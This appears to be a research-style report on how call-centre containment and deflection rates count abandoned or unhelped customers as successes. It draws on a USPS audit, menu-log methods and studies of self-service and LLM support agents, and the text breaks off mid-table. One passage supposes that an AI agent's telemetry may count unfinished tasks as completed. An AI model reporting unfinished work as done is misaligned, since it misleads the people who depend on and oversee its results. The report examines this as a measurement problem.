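# What call-centre containment and deflection rates show about counting the completed tasks of AI agents

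## How support automation works and what it counts

Customer-support automation uses phone menus, help pages and chatbots to handle customers' questions before a human employee has to. A phone menu, or interactive voice response (IVR) system, answers a call and takes instructions by keypad or speech. Call centres have mostly judged automated support by how many customers never reached staff, relying largely on two measures. The containment rate is the share of contacts entering an automated system that are never passed to a human. The deflection rate is the estimated share of would-be contacts that never reach a human because the customer used self-service first. A company can calculate either rate without finding out whether the customer's problem was resolved.

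In this report, "representative" means a human employee who answers customers. The industry usually says "agent", but that word now also means a kind of software.

### One missing parcel

A customer calls the United States Postal Service because her parcel is marked "delivered" but hasn't arrived. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) describes the phone menu for such a call. She hears a recorded welcome and chooses English or Spanish. If this is her first call of the day, she can say in a short menu whether she is calling about a current service alert, such as severe weather. At the main menu she chooses package tracking and enters her tracking number, and the system reads out the status from the carrier's database. If she stays on the line, she hears a recorded thank-you and the call ends.

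The menu can serve the caller only at the readout. If she needs more than the menu offers, it can transfer her to a representative. She can hang up at any point: during the greeting, in either menu, halfway through entering the tracking number, after the readout, or on hold after a transfer. A noticeable share of callers can leave as early as the greeting. Peterson and Suhm (2005) trace 4,319 calls through an illustrative menu in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit of an automated response system*, a patent now held by Verizon, and 234 of those callers (5.4 percent) hang up before choosing anything.

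Our customer hears the readout "delivered", which she already knew. She hangs up and goes to the carrier's website. There she could find an answer on a help page, leave, or start a help request. She starts a request, and the form displays a suggested article about missing parcels. She reads its advice to ask the neighbours and wait a day, then closes the form without submitting it.

In the evening she tries the chatbot. It could solve the problem, perhaps by opening a search for the parcel, or transfer her to a representative, but it only repeats the tracking status, and she closes the window. The next morning she rings again and this time reaches a representative, who finds the parcel at the wrong depot and arranges delivery.

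### Why companies automate

Peterson and Suhm put the cost of staff at four or more times all other call-centre costs combined. The USPS Office of Inspector General found that Postal Service representatives cost about $0.79 a minute and spent an average of 7 minutes 27 seconds on a parcel-tracking inquiry, or about $5.91 per call. Because a call that stays in the menu adds no cost, the auditors credited the menu with savings of close to $69 million in fiscal year 2020, from nearly 12 million contained tracking calls.

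That sum multiplies contained calls by the price of an average conversation. The auditors point out that this average may be too high for contained calls, because the menu handles the simple questions and representatives get the harder ones. The sum also gives a caller who hung up in disgust the same value as one who got an answer. This is reasonable for estimating the wage bill, provided the disgusted caller doesn't ring back.

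Other estimates differ in size, but all find self-service cheaper than live contact. Fluss (2017), in *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs*, gave $3.00 to $6.50 for a typical call with a representative, against $0.03 to $0.25 a minute in the automated menu. The research firm Gartner (2019) reported averages of $8.01 for a live contact and about $0.10 for self-service. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives medians of $13.50 and $1.84. Because the 2019 figures are averages and the 2024 figures are medians, they do not show that self-service became eighteen times more expensive in five years. According to McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities*, companies that raise containment by 5 to 20 percent and get better at identifying callers automatically can cut total call-centre costs by 10 to 30 percent within months.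 This is a consultancy's summary of its own experience, but it shows how directly managers could connect the containment rate to costs.

One more call through an existing menu costs almost nothing. This is less true of software built on language models, which uses paid computing in every exchange. Gartner (2026) predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore representatives cost. The forecast may turn out to be wrong, but any price per resolution depends on somebody deciding what counts as a resolution.

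### From touch-tone menus to language models

In 1964 IBM introduced equipment that let people query a mainframe by touch-tone telephone and hear a spoken reply. Call centres didn't widely adopt touch-tone menus until much later. In a patent filed in 2002, Peterson and Suhm wrote that the menus had been introduced more than a decade earlier, and described call centres as enthusiastic about them and callers as hostile. The Postal Service installed its first menu in 1996.

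Speech recognition spread through call centres in the 2000s as computing became cheaper and a common programming standard, VoiceXML, replaced suppliers' own. Peterson and Suhm compared menu designs for one call centre by how much of representatives' time each saved per call. The original touch-tone menu saved 17 seconds and a better one saved 26, and they projected that a version with speech recognition would save 34. With 15 million calls a year, at 52 cents a minute, the nine-second gain from improving the touch-tone menu was worth more than $1 million annually. When the Postal Service overhauled its menu in 2015, its stated aims included higher containment and a better experience for callers.

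Scripted chatbots moved the phone menu into a text window. An author writes a flow for each topic, and the software directs the customer to one. The Decoder reported that the parcel firm DPD has run a service chatbot since 2019, when chatbots that compose their own answers were still uncommon.

DPD was also involved in a well-known case from the next stage. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was looking for a parcel and could not get DPD's chatbot to connect him with a representative, Fortune (2024) reported. He asked it instead for a joke and then for a poem about useless chatbots, which it wrote. It also swore at him. DPD switched off the AI function, according to the Cyprus Mail (2024). The company said that an AI element had worked in the chat for years and that an error followed a system update. The Decoder inferred from the replies that the chatbot used a large language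 model. TechInformed reported that Beauchamp still had not found his parcel.

A chatbot of this kind only talks, whereas an AI agent is software built on a language model that takes several actions by itself to finish a task. It might look up the parcel, open a search and issue a refund. Agents were still new to most support departments in spring 2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 265 service leaders. The leaders valued AI agents more than before, but did not place them among the ten technologies they valued most at the time or expected to value most in two years.

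### What each count means

A transfer occurs when the automated system hands a contact to a representative. Every other contact counts as contained, so the containment and transfer rates add up to 100 percent. A transfer is not always a failure. Peterson and Suhm call it partial automation when the menu completes some of the work first. For example, a caller who has already keyed in an account number saves the representative about 15 seconds. Other callers, such as those with an insurance claim, may need a specialist.

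Deflection is harder to count because it concerns contacts that did not take place. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Glossary of Terms* defines it narrowly, as a case in which somebody starts a request for help, uses a suggested answer and does not complete the request. *Apportioning Knowledge Article deflection success by category* (2024), a post on a software supplier's user forum, describes a help desk with a looser rule, which counts one deflection whenever a customer views an article and raises no ticket in the next 24 hours. Calabrio, which sells call-centre software, calls a chat "contained" only if the customer solved the problem without a transfer, and adds that businesses often call the same rate "deflection". A log of transfers cannot show whether the customer solved the problem, so two companies with the same containment rate may be reporting different things.

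The USPS Office of Inspector General defines the abandonment rate as covering callers who hang up before completing the call flow. That excludes our customer, who heard the readout to the end but still had no parcel. She would count if abandonment meant leaving before getting what one came for.

Resolution means that the customer's problem is solved. Confirming this takes evidence from outside the transfer log, such as the customer's word or a record that the parcel arrived. However, Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* shows that some chatbot software also counts a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves the closing survey blank.

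Applied to the missing parcel, the counts come out like this:

| Contact | Contained | Deflected | Transferred | Abandoned | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu: she hears "delivered" and hangs up | Yes | Not applicable | No | No by the call flow, yes by her purpose | No |
| Help page: she reads the article and drops her request | Not applicable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot: she reads "delivered" and closes the window | Yes | Not applicable | No | Yes | No |
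| Second call: a representative finds the parcel | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the customer's three contacts with the phone menu or the chatbot were contained, a rate of 67 percent, and her use of the help page counts as a deflection. A human agent, not the automation, solved her problem, during the one contact that lowered the containment rate.

The results also depend on whether a company counts issues or contacts. The Consortium for Service Innovation separates an issue from the attempts to resolve it, and this customer made four attempts to resolve one issue. A company that counts contacts would record mostly successes, while one that counts issues would record one customer, served late and by a human. Some software is designed to link repeated attempts. For example, Google Cloud's *Class MetricType (1.34.1)* lists a rate for contained sessions in which the user does not call back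 within 24 hours. That rate would exclude her evening chat only if the company could match it to the next morning's phone call.

### Metric-positive failure

A metric-positive failure is a failure that the metric counts as a success. The customer's first call and her chat are both examples if the metric is containment. Beauchamp's conversation with DPD is another under the plain definition of containment, because no representative took it over, regardless of how DPD logged it. *IVR Optimization Transforms a “Necessary Evil” into a Wellspring of Value*, from the supplier NICE, acknowledges that some organisations count a frustrated hang-up as containment, and the USPS Office of Inspector General found that the Postal Service counted its calls that way.

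Other failures do show up in the figures. If the chatbot can't help and hands the customer over, the containment rate falls and a manager can ask why. But callers who hang up in the phone menu may not be counted at all. In Robinson's *What Percentage of Callers Abandon in an IVR?*, a question-and-answer page for call-centre staff, one contributor would start counting abandoned calls only after the menu, though he would still monitor hang-ups inside it. A centre that counted this way without monitoring them would miss those failures. Another contributor says that about 15 percent of callers hang up in the menu on average, which is hearsay but gives an idea of how many people could be left out.

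A calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 people ring a phone menu. Fifty get their answer there, 30 go on to a representative and 20 give up. Then ten more people ring, and all of them give up.

- If the company counts giving up as containment, its rate rises from 70 to 72.7 percent.
- If it leaves those callers out, the rate stays at 62.5 percent.
- If it counts only answered callers as successes, out of everyone who rang, the rate falls from 50 to 45.5 percent.

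If a call centre leaves callers who give up out of its containment rate, the rate does not reflect the extra failures when the menu gets worse. If it counts them as contained, the rate rises with those failures, and a manager who trusts it will think the menu is improving.

Most of the calls counted as contained can be failures. In another of Peterson and Suhm's worked examples, with 3,636 calls, the menu fully served 2 percent of callers, while 18.7 percent abandoned the call without getting useful information. The abandoned calls may include some where people hung up on hold, but if all of them ended in the menu, the containment rate would be 20.7 percent and about nine in ten contained calls would be failures. Peterson and Suhm credited the menu only with tasks that callers completed in it, so call centres had a better way to count available by 2002.

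Call-centre systems had a narrow job, and customers could call again. AI agents do longer work, often out of the user's sight, and companies build their dashboards from telemetry, the data a deployed system logs about its own runs. If a call-centre measure can count a customer who gave up as a solved problem, an agent's telemetry may also count unfinished tasks as completed.

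## How a caller who hangs up becomes a contained call

The containment rate credits a company with customers who gave up because the rate comes from a subtraction:

containment rate = (contacts − transfers) / contacts

Neither input contains anything about how a customer fared inside the system. Suppose somebody did know this and could sort a month's calls by outcome. Let N be all the calls and T the transferred ones. Let S be the calls in which the menu solved the problem, M those in which the caller left with a wrong or useless answer, and G those in which the caller gave up. Every call belongs to one of these groups, so N − T equals S + M + G, and

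containment rate = (S + M + G) / N

Customers the menu served make up only part of the numerator. For a given number of calls, the rate changes only when T changes. If a new menu keeps 50 callers in every 1,000 from reaching a representative, containment rises by five percentage points, whether the menu solved their problems, misled them or wore them out.

Calls that never reach a representative also include wrong numbers and dropped connections. Carmeli (2014), in a talk on a master's thesis at the Technion in Israel, analysed about 45 million calls to a medium-sized bank's phone menu between May 2008 and June 2009. Customers asked for a representative in 38.4 percent of the calls, and a table lists the other 61.6 percent as "served only by IVR". In a tenth of the calls, customers only identified themselves in the menu. Some of them may have gone on to a representative, but any who hung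 up are in the "served" row. Carmeli's closing list of open questions included how to recognise that a customer has abandoned self-service.

### One call in the log

A phone menu can record much more than arrivals and transfers. Peterson and Suhm describe a log with one line for each state of the call, usually each prompt the system plays. Each line records when the call reached that state and what happened there. The invented call below follows this format. The caller has found a delivery notice on her door and wants the parcel redelivered.

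| Time | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Greeting | Plays to the end |
| 14:02:24 | Language menu | Caller presses 1 for English |
| 14:02:31 | Main menu | No response within the time limit |
| 14:02:58 | Main menu | Caller asks to hear it again |
| 14:03:26 | Main menu | Caller presses 4 for redelivery |
| 14:03:33 | Number on the notice | System rejects the entry |
| 14:04:05 | Number on the notice | System rejects the entry |
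| 14:04:37 | End of call | Caller hangs up, no transfer |

Anyone who reads all eight lines will guess that she failed. But the containment formula uses only the part of the last line that records whether the call was transferred. The last line would look the same if the system had accepted her number and booked a new delivery. It would also look the same if the system had confirmed a delivery that the local post office never made, and in that case the whole log would read like a success.

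The standard reports of the time had less detail than this log. They gave totals of how often each prompt played, which the industry called peg counts, with no link to individual calls. Her call would add three to the main menu's total, two to the number prompt's, and one to the count of calls that ended in the menu, which the reports classed as "resolved". A manager couldn't tell from peg counts whether three plays of the main menu came from three callers who understood it at once or from one caller who didn't.

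The containment rate also depends on when she hangs up. If the menu had stopped asking for her number and put her in the queue for a representative, she might have waited a minute and then hung up, still without her parcel and without having spoken to anyone. That call would have counted as a transfer and lowered the rate. Her actual call raises the rate because she hung up before any transfer, though the outcome for her is the same.

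### A higher rate with fewer customers helped

Companies can change their containment rate by changing how easily callers reach a representative. Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 calls a day, and its main menu includes the option to speak to a representative. The company then moves that option so that callers hear it only after trying an automated service.

| | Option in the main menu | Option hidden |
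|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transferred | 220 | 160 |
| Solved in the menu | 500 | 510 |
| Gave up | 280 | 330 |
| Containment rate | 78% | 84% |
| Customers helped, if representatives solve every transferred call | 720 | 670 |

Sixty callers who would have reached a representative no longer do. Ten of them solve their problem in the menu, which is a real gain, but the other fifty give up. Containment rises by six points even though fifty fewer customers get help.

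The result doesn't depend on the generous assumption that representatives solve every call. If they solve a share r of the calls they receive, the company helps 500 + 220r customers before the change and 510 + 160r after it. The difference is 10 − 60r, so hiding the option leaves fewer customers helped whenever representatives solve more than one call in six.

The company's saving depends on whether the fifty callers who gave up ring again. The USPS Office of Inspector General calculated that a conversation about a parcel costs $5.91, so sixty fewer transfers save about $355 a day. If the fifty ring again the next day and reach a representative, the company loses about $296 of that saving. If they never ring again, it keeps the whole saving but hasn't solved their problems. The containment rate on the first day is 84 percent in both cases.

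Conversely, a manager who puts the option back helps fifty more customers a day but has to explain a six-point drop in containment. According to McKinsey, many organisations track only containment, not satisfaction with the menu, so a manager at one of them might have no other figure to cite.

### The Postal Service's 78 percent

The best public record of a containment rate comes from the United States Postal Service. Its phone menu received more than 72 million calls in fiscal year 2018 and more than 90 million in fiscal year 2020. The containment rate rose from 62 percent in fiscal year 2018 to 78 percent in the first eight months of fiscal year 2021, close to the target of 80 percent. In September 2021 the USPS Office of Inspector General concluded that the rate was overstated, because the Postal Service counted every call without a transfer as successfully contained.

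The Postal Service already had data that could have made it cautious. Its system separated "graceful disconnects", in which the customer stayed on the line for the closing thank-you message, from "customer-ended" calls, in which the customer hung up before it. Both counted as contained, and most contained calls were customer-ended. Since containment was 78 percent, fewer than 39 in every 100 calls lasted until the thank-you message. The Postal Service did not use the distinction in any formal metric. It did calculate an abandonment rate, but only for callers who hung up while queuing for a representative, not for those who hung up in the menu.

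Not all customer-ended calls are failures. Someone who rings for a post office's opening hours has no reason to wait for a thank-you after hearing them. The auditors note that some callers hang up satisfied and others frustrated, and that the timing of the hang-up does not show which. Whether a call counts as customer-ended or as a graceful disconnect depends on how long the caller stays on the line, not on whether the answer was useful.

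The rates for different kinds of call show more than the overall figure does. In the first eight months of fiscal year 2021 they were:

| Kind of call | Containment rate |
|---|---|
| General inquiry | 93% |
| Passports | 91% |
| Post office lookup | 90% |
| Package tracking | 72% |
| International tracking | 63% |
| Redelivery | 62% |
| Hold mail | 60% |
| Change of address | 56% |
| Calls that need specialised expertise | Often below 5% |

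The auditors' explanation is that the menu gave information well but completed tasks less well, and that is probably part of it. But the top two rows are odd. The only passport help the menu could give by itself was finding a post office that accepts applications. The 91 percent could mean that about nine in ten passport callers wanted exactly that, or that many wanted something else and hung up when they found that the menu didn't offer it.

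The system puts every call in the "general inquiry" category at the start and moves it only if the caller's later choices place it in another. A caller who hangs up during the greeting has made no choices, so the call should stay in this category and count as contained. The auditors don't draw this inference or say how many such calls there were. But the category held nearly half of all calls, and 93 percent of those were contained, so more than half of the Postal Service's contained calls must have come from a category that gives almost no information about them.

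A low containment rate is good at the bottom of the table, where the auditors describe the high transfer rates as a positive attribute. Under a single 80 percent target for all calls, each of these correct transfers counts against the Postal Service.

#### What the survey adds

The Postal Service also asked callers about the menu. In fiscal year 2020, nearly four in ten respondents had not resolved their issue in the menu, about 26 percent were very dissatisfied, and 20 percent found the menu very complex to use. The split in the invented example is plausible by comparison, since 280 of its 780 contained callers, or 36 percent, gave up.

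The survey probably missed many of the callers who matter most here, those who hung up halfway, because the Postal Service offered it to people who had completed a call flow. About 694,000 callers answered in fiscal year 2020, fewer than one for every hundred calls. People with a grievance may also be more willing to answer, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Multiplying the 78 percent by the share of resolved cases therefore wouldn't give a reliable resolution rate.

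The share of respondents who were very or mostly satisfied nonetheless rose from 44 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 57 percent in 2020. More of them found the menu easy to use, and fewer had needed several calls about the same matter. In 2019 the Postal Service had worked on the package-tracking part of the menu, where containment rose from 48 percent in 2018 to 72 percent in 2021. It seems that the menu improved and that some of the rise in containment came from callers getting what they needed. The Postal Service's case therefore differs from the invented call centre's. Its containment rate overstated its success, but the auditors found no evidence that service was getting worse as the rate rose.

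The ten-point rise in containment between March and May 2020 is harder to interpret. During those months the pandemic brought more parcels, more delays and more calls about them. The auditors credit the improved tracking menu, and they may be right, since many callers would have been content to hear that their parcel was late but on its way. Others would have wanted a person to look for it, and if they hung up when the menu repeated the tracking status, their calls also raised the containment rate.

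The satisfaction score was also about to become harder to compare across years. The Postal Service combined its survey of menu users with a survey of customers who had spoken to a representative. Through 2020 the menu survey made up 75 percent of the combined score, which was 60.03 that year. From fiscal year 2021 the Postal Service pooled the raw answers instead, which would reduce the menu survey's weight to about 59 percent if each survey drew as many answers as before. The auditors recalculated the 2020 score this way and got 61.90. The two results imply scores of about 57 for the menu and about 69 for representatives. The 2021 target was 60.03, so the Postal Service could have beaten it by nearly two points without any change in customers' experience.

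#### Savings and promises

The saving of close to $69 million that the auditors credited to the menu depends on the same count. The menu also transferred about 10 million package-tracking calls, which cost nearly $58 million in representatives' pay, and from this the auditors concluded that the Postal Service must maximise its containment rate. But a page earlier they had found that the rate was overstated. As long as the Postal Service counts abandoned calls as contained, it can raise the rate by making more callers hang up.

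Some of the contained callers must have rung again. If four in ten had rung back and reached a representative, the saving would shrink to about $41 million. That share comes from the survey of all menu users and may not fit tracking calls, and not everyone with an unresolved problem rings back. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how much the saving depends on what callers did after hanging up. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the menu saves enough money to be worth having.

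The auditors' only recommendation was that the Postal Service report two new rates, one for calls that were complete and contained and one for calls that were incomplete and abandoned. The call from the woman with the delivery notice would then no longer count as a success, but a call in which someone heard all of a useless answer still would, because the call flow was complete.

Management agreed to the recommendation and promised reporting on the menu's "utilization" in five phases, starting in the second quarter of fiscal year 2022 and ending by 31 December 2022. "Utilization" is vaguer than the auditors' "complete" and "abandoned", but they accepted the plan as responsive. In March 2026, more than three years after the deadline, the USPS Office of Inspector General's website still listed the recommendation as open, with management's initial agreement and no final resolution. The listing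 doesn't prove that the Postal Service never built the reports, because the auditors had said they would close the recommendation only after confirming in writing that it could be closed.

### Counting saved time instead

Specialists had described the flaw nineteen years before the audit. In a patent application of March 2002, Peterson and Suhm called conventional menu reports inaccurate because the reports counted any call that ended in the menu as resolved, "regardless of whether the caller obtained any useful information". They also covered the subject in a conference abstract, *Evaluating commercial touch-tone and speech-enabled telephone voice user interfaces using a single measure* (Suhm and Peterson, 2001), and a journal article, *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs* (Suhm and Peterson, 2002).

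Their alternative starts with the tasks that callers complete in the menu and estimates how long a representative would have needed to do each one. The method in the patent has five steps.

1. Reconstruct each call's path through the menu. A detailed log is the best source, but getting one meant changing the menu's program, which Peterson and Suhm considered error-prone and disruptive. They worked from recordings of whole calls instead. Software detected the keys that the caller pressed and some of the prompts, then searched a map of the menu for the path that fitted both.
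2. Look up which tasks the caller completed on that path. The patent has four kinds: identifying the caller, routing the call to the right place, delivering information and carrying out a transaction. A table lists the points in the menu that a call can reach only if a given task is done.
3. Group the calls into profiles, so that all calls with the same combination of completed tasks and the same ending are together.
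4. Put a number of seconds on each task. The analyst can time representatives doing it in recorded conversations, or use standard values from other call centres.
5. Add up the seconds for each profile, multiply by the share of calls that fit it, and add the results.

In symbols, if f(i) is the share of calls in profile i, B(j) is the time saved by task j, and A(i,j) is 1 when calls in profile i include task j and 0 when they don't, then

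time saved per call = sum over i of [ f(i) × sum over j of A(i,j) × B(j) ]

In their worked example of 3,636 calls, one profile consists of callers who entered an account number, heard some useful information and then went to a general representative. Entering the account number saves 15 seconds of a representative's time and hearing the information saves 40, for a total of 55 seconds per call. About 1 percent of calls fit this profile, so it adds roughly 0.6 seconds to the average saving per call. Across all profiles, the menu saved an average of 13.4 seconds per call.

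Callers entered an account number in 41.5 percent of the calls, which accounts for about 6.2 of the 13.4 seconds. At most 20.7 percent of the calls ended without a representative, so at least half of those account numbers came from callers who went on to speak to one. The containment rate gives no credit for any of this work. The two measures also disagree about other kinds of call:

| Call | Containment rate | Time saved |
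|---|---|---|
| Caller hangs up during the greeting | Success | None |
| Caller enters an account number, then reaches a general representative | Failure | 15 seconds |
| Caller enters an account number and hears useful information, then reaches a general representative | Failure | 55 seconds |
| Menu sends the caller to the wrong specialist | Failure | The routing counts as a loss |
| Caller hears that a missing parcel is "delivered" and hangs up | Success | 40 seconds |

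The loss for a wrong transfer reflects the time the first representative spends finding out that the caller belongs elsewhere. The example call centre lost an average of 2.8 seconds per call to such transfers. In another of Peterson and Suhm's examples, only 215 of 307 transferred calls, or 70 percent, went to the right group of representatives. A wrong transfer lowers containment and also leaves the caller with the wrong group.

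Peterson and Suhm drew the reconstructed paths as a tree, labelled each branch with the number of calls that took it, and compared the tree to a funnel with leaks. In their illustrative menu of 4,319 calls, 9.6 percent of callers reached a second way of identifying themselves, and only 14 percent of these got through it. The rest hung up or went to a representative. A containment report would have counted these hang-ups as successes, whereas the tree would show a designer which prompt to rewrite first.

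The method can also produce a target. An analyst reviews a few hundred conversations between callers and representatives and marks every task that a menu could have done. In one example, these tasks took up 23.1 seconds of the average conversation. Representatives handled 72 percent of calls, so further automation could save at most 16.6 seconds per call, averaged across all calls. That limit is based on what callers asked for, whereas the audit gives no such basis for the Postal Service's 80 percent target. The auditors note that containment has no universal benchmarks because menus and industries differ so much.

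The last row of the table shows a limit of Peterson and Suhm's method. In the lookup table, information counts as provided once the caller reaches the point where the system reads it out. The customer with the missing parcel would therefore still count as 40 seconds saved, even though hearing "delivered" did not help her. The method no longer counts callers as successes if they left without any information, but it cannot use menu data alone to exclude those whose information was no help.

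The measure of time saved also doesn't count the harm to callers who give up. In the invented call centre, suppose that a call solved in the menu saves 300 seconds and that every transferred caller first enters an account number, which saves 15. The menu saves 153.3 seconds per call before the company hides the option to speak to a representative, and 155.4 afterwards. This gain is much smaller than the six-point rise in containment, but the measure still improves on a day when fifty fewer customers got help. It gives the fifty extra callers who gave up a value of zero, which is correct if the question is how much work the menu took off the representatives. To learn how its customers fared, the company also needs a separate count of callers who left without help. Peterson and Suhm included one such measure, the rate of callers who abandon without information, among the figures they proposed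 to extract automatically from the logs for routine monitoring.

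## How deflection counts contacts that never happened

A call that nobody made leaves no entry in the log, unlike one abandoned in a phone menu. When a company counts a reader of a help page as a call avoided, it claims that she would have called if the page hadn't existed. Researchers call this unobserved alternative a counterfactual. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) point out in *RehearsalBench* that a contact centre observes only the outcome of the decision it makes.

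The quantity that deflection is supposed to measure is

contacts avoided = contacts customers would have made without self-service − contacts they made with it

A company can count the contacts it receives, but it has to estimate or assume how many were avoided. According to Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, a company measuring deflection must find out both whether the customer solved the problem and whether she would otherwise have asked for help. The common formulas leave out at least one of these.

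### The formulas and what they assume

| Measure | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Visits without a ticket | (visits − tickets) / visits | Every visitor would otherwise have made contact |
| Sessions per ticket | self-service sessions / tickets | A higher ratio means fewer contacts |
| Survey | visitors × share who say that the page helped and that they would otherwise have called | People know what they would have done, and those who answer resemble those who don't |
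| Dropped requests | requests begun − requests submitted, where the form suggested an article | Customers dropped the request because the article helped |

Deskgraph's *Ticket deflection is a vanity metric* illustrates the first formula with a help centre that gets 10,000 visits and 3,000 tickets, a deflection rate of 70 percent. The other 7,000 visitors include people who found nothing useful and decided a ticket wasn't worth the effort.

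Some companies wait before counting a deflection. One participant in the forum thread *Apportioning Knowledge Article deflection success by category* counts one if the reader reports no incident with the same or similar keywords within three days, but another objects that this is not, in general, a deflection. ServiceNow, which runs the forum, now calls deflection insufficient on its own and checks whether users contact support within 24 hours of using self-service. A longer wait excludes more of the readers who come back, but the count still includes readers who would never have made contact.

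The ratio of sessions to tickets has the same weakness, since it rises when a company hides its contact form. It also rises when a customer who can't find an answer starts five sessions.

With a survey, a company can at least ask readers whether they would otherwise have phoned, and Salesforce suggests a few simple questions for this. But a reader who has just found her answer may not know whether she would have phoned, or may not have needed the answer enough to call.

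Dropped requests are better evidence, because the customer had already started asking for help, and Salesforce counts them as deflections. But the customer with the missing parcel also dropped her request, then rang the next morning. This is a reason to report self-service success as a separate rate from implicit and explicit deflection, as Baca (2022) does in *Recommendations for Improved Self-Service Success and Deflection Measurements and Results*. ServiceNow's *Self-Solve Performance page in Assistant analytics* describes a dashboard that sorts deflection attempts into "resolved", "response provided", "no response provided" and "not resolved", so a manager can at least see how many customers got a response without a recorded resolution.

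### Ten thousand readers

In an invented example, 10,000 people read a help article and 500 of them open a ticket. The dashboard shows 9,500 deflections. But only 1,000 of the readers would have called if the article hadn't existed. The company receives 500 tickets instead of 1,000 calls, so it avoids at most 500 contacts. If another 100 readers phone later without opening a ticket, it avoids at most 400.

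At Gartner's median of $13.50 per live contact, 9,500 deflections look like a saving of $128,250. Five hundred are worth $6,750.

In symbols, let V be the number of readers, q the share who would have made contact without the article, and C the contacts they make with it. Then

deflections on the dashboard = V − C

contacts avoided = qV − C

The dashboard overcounts deflections by V(1 − q), which here is 9,000 readers. This error doesn't depend on how good the article is. If a search engine sends 5,000 more readers who are merely curious, and none of them opens a ticket, the dashboard count rises to 14,500 deflections, but the company still avoids at most 500 contacts.

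The true figure can also be negative. If only 400 of the original readers would have called without the article, the dashboard would still show 9,500 deflections, even though the article had produced at least 100 extra contacts, perhaps by confusing people or telling them about a refund they could claim.

### When self-service increased contact

*Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?* reports a field study at the call centre of a large US health insurer, where customers' use of a self-service website led to 14 percent more telephone calls. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in calls among customers who use the website with the change among comparable customers who don't.

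Calls about information that was unambiguous and easy to find on the website fell by 29 percent, while calls about ambiguous information rose substantially. The study attributes the rise to customers seeing far more about their policies, claims and coverage than before, some of which left them uncertain. A visits-minus-tickets formula would have credited the insurer with a deflection for every visit that no ticket followed, whether the page was clear or confusing.

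Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, studied online banking at a large US bank. They took 40,027 customers who had enrolled in 2006 and used the service, and matched each to a customer who had enrolled but never used it. The matching drew on how long customers had been with the bank, their products and balances, and their earlier transactions in each channel. Campbell and Frei then split the users at the median of 18 online transactions in six months. The more active half changed as follows, relative to the matched non-users:

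| Channel | Change in monthly transactions |
|---|---|
| Branch | +9% |
| Call-centre staff | +4% |
| Cash machine | −10% |
| Automated phone system | −59% |
| All channels, including online | +28% |

Online banking replaced calls to a machine. It didn't replace conversations with staff, which became slightly more frequent.

In the unadjusted averages, active users made about ten online transactions a month. Their transactions in all other channels fell by 0.74 a month, while those of the matched non-users rose by 0.48, a difference of about 1.2. A bank whose deflection count treated each online transaction as one avoided in another channel would have overstated the reduction about eightfold. It would also have reported a fall in transactions through branches and call-centre staff, when these had risen.

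Campbell and Frei estimated that serving an active online user cost about 18 percent more than before. An online transaction cost 9 percent as much as one in a branch, but customers made so many online transactions that their total cost exceeded the savings on phone menus and cash machines. The 18 percent figure is less certain than the transaction counts because the bank's unit costs include equipment whose cost doesn't vary with traffic in the short term.

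Neither study assigned customers at random. Someone may start using an insurer's website because she is ill, or online banking because she is buying a house, and either event could also have made her call more. This is less likely at the bank, because Campbell and Frei found no difference in trends before enrolment and adjusted for accounts and balances. Both studies also predate language models, but they are still strong evidence against counting every use of self-service as an avoided contact.

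### Experiments with language-model agents

Recent experiments assign customers at random, but only after they have made contact. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tested an AI agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme. For eight days they randomly assigned customers to either this agent or the company's older scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

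| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a representative | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Representatives' time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

The share of conversations that needed a representative fell by almost half, from 36.7 to 19.2 percent, but representatives' time per customer fell by only 30 percent. If representatives spent time only on the conversations they took over, they spent an average of about 299 seconds on each with the old bot and 376 with the new one. The new bot probably handled the easier cases and left the longer ones. Time per customer is therefore a better guide to the saving than the share of conversations closed.

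Repeat contact fell too, so the agent doesn't seem to have raised its closure rate by sending customers away to try again. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five, which could mean that the agent only postponed some contacts. The test had no group without a bot, so it measures the gain from replacing one bot with another and can't show how many contacts either bot avoided.

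*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that had a comparison group without the AI agent. In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to supervise an AI agent that handled standardised problems, with the option to take over, or to handle every chat themselves. The agent shortened the standardised chats by 16.8 percent and had no detectable effect on whether customers returned with the same issue within seven days, but ratings for these chats fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

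In this experiment, we know a representative would have handled each chat if the agent had not. The agent finished 3,874 of its 11,069 chats (35 percent) without anyone taking over. Each of these saved a representative most of a conversation, though not the time spent supervising. Customers in these chats came back about as often as customers in similar chats that representatives handled, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower. When the monitoring software called in a representative because the customer was already frustrated, the return rate was six percentage points higher than in comparable chats. These narrower comparisons rely on matching, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

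Every customer in the Alibaba experiment had first gone through an older, rule-based chatbot, so the experiment includes no data on customers who gave up at that stage.

### Leaving some customers without the tool

The most reliable way to measure deflection is to withhold the tool from a randomly chosen group of customers, called a holdout group, and count how often they make contact. Suppose the company in the invented example has 100,000 customers and hides its article from half of them.

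| | Article visible | Article hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Readers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Contacts from readers | 600 | None |
| Contacts from everyone else | 2,000 | 3,000 |
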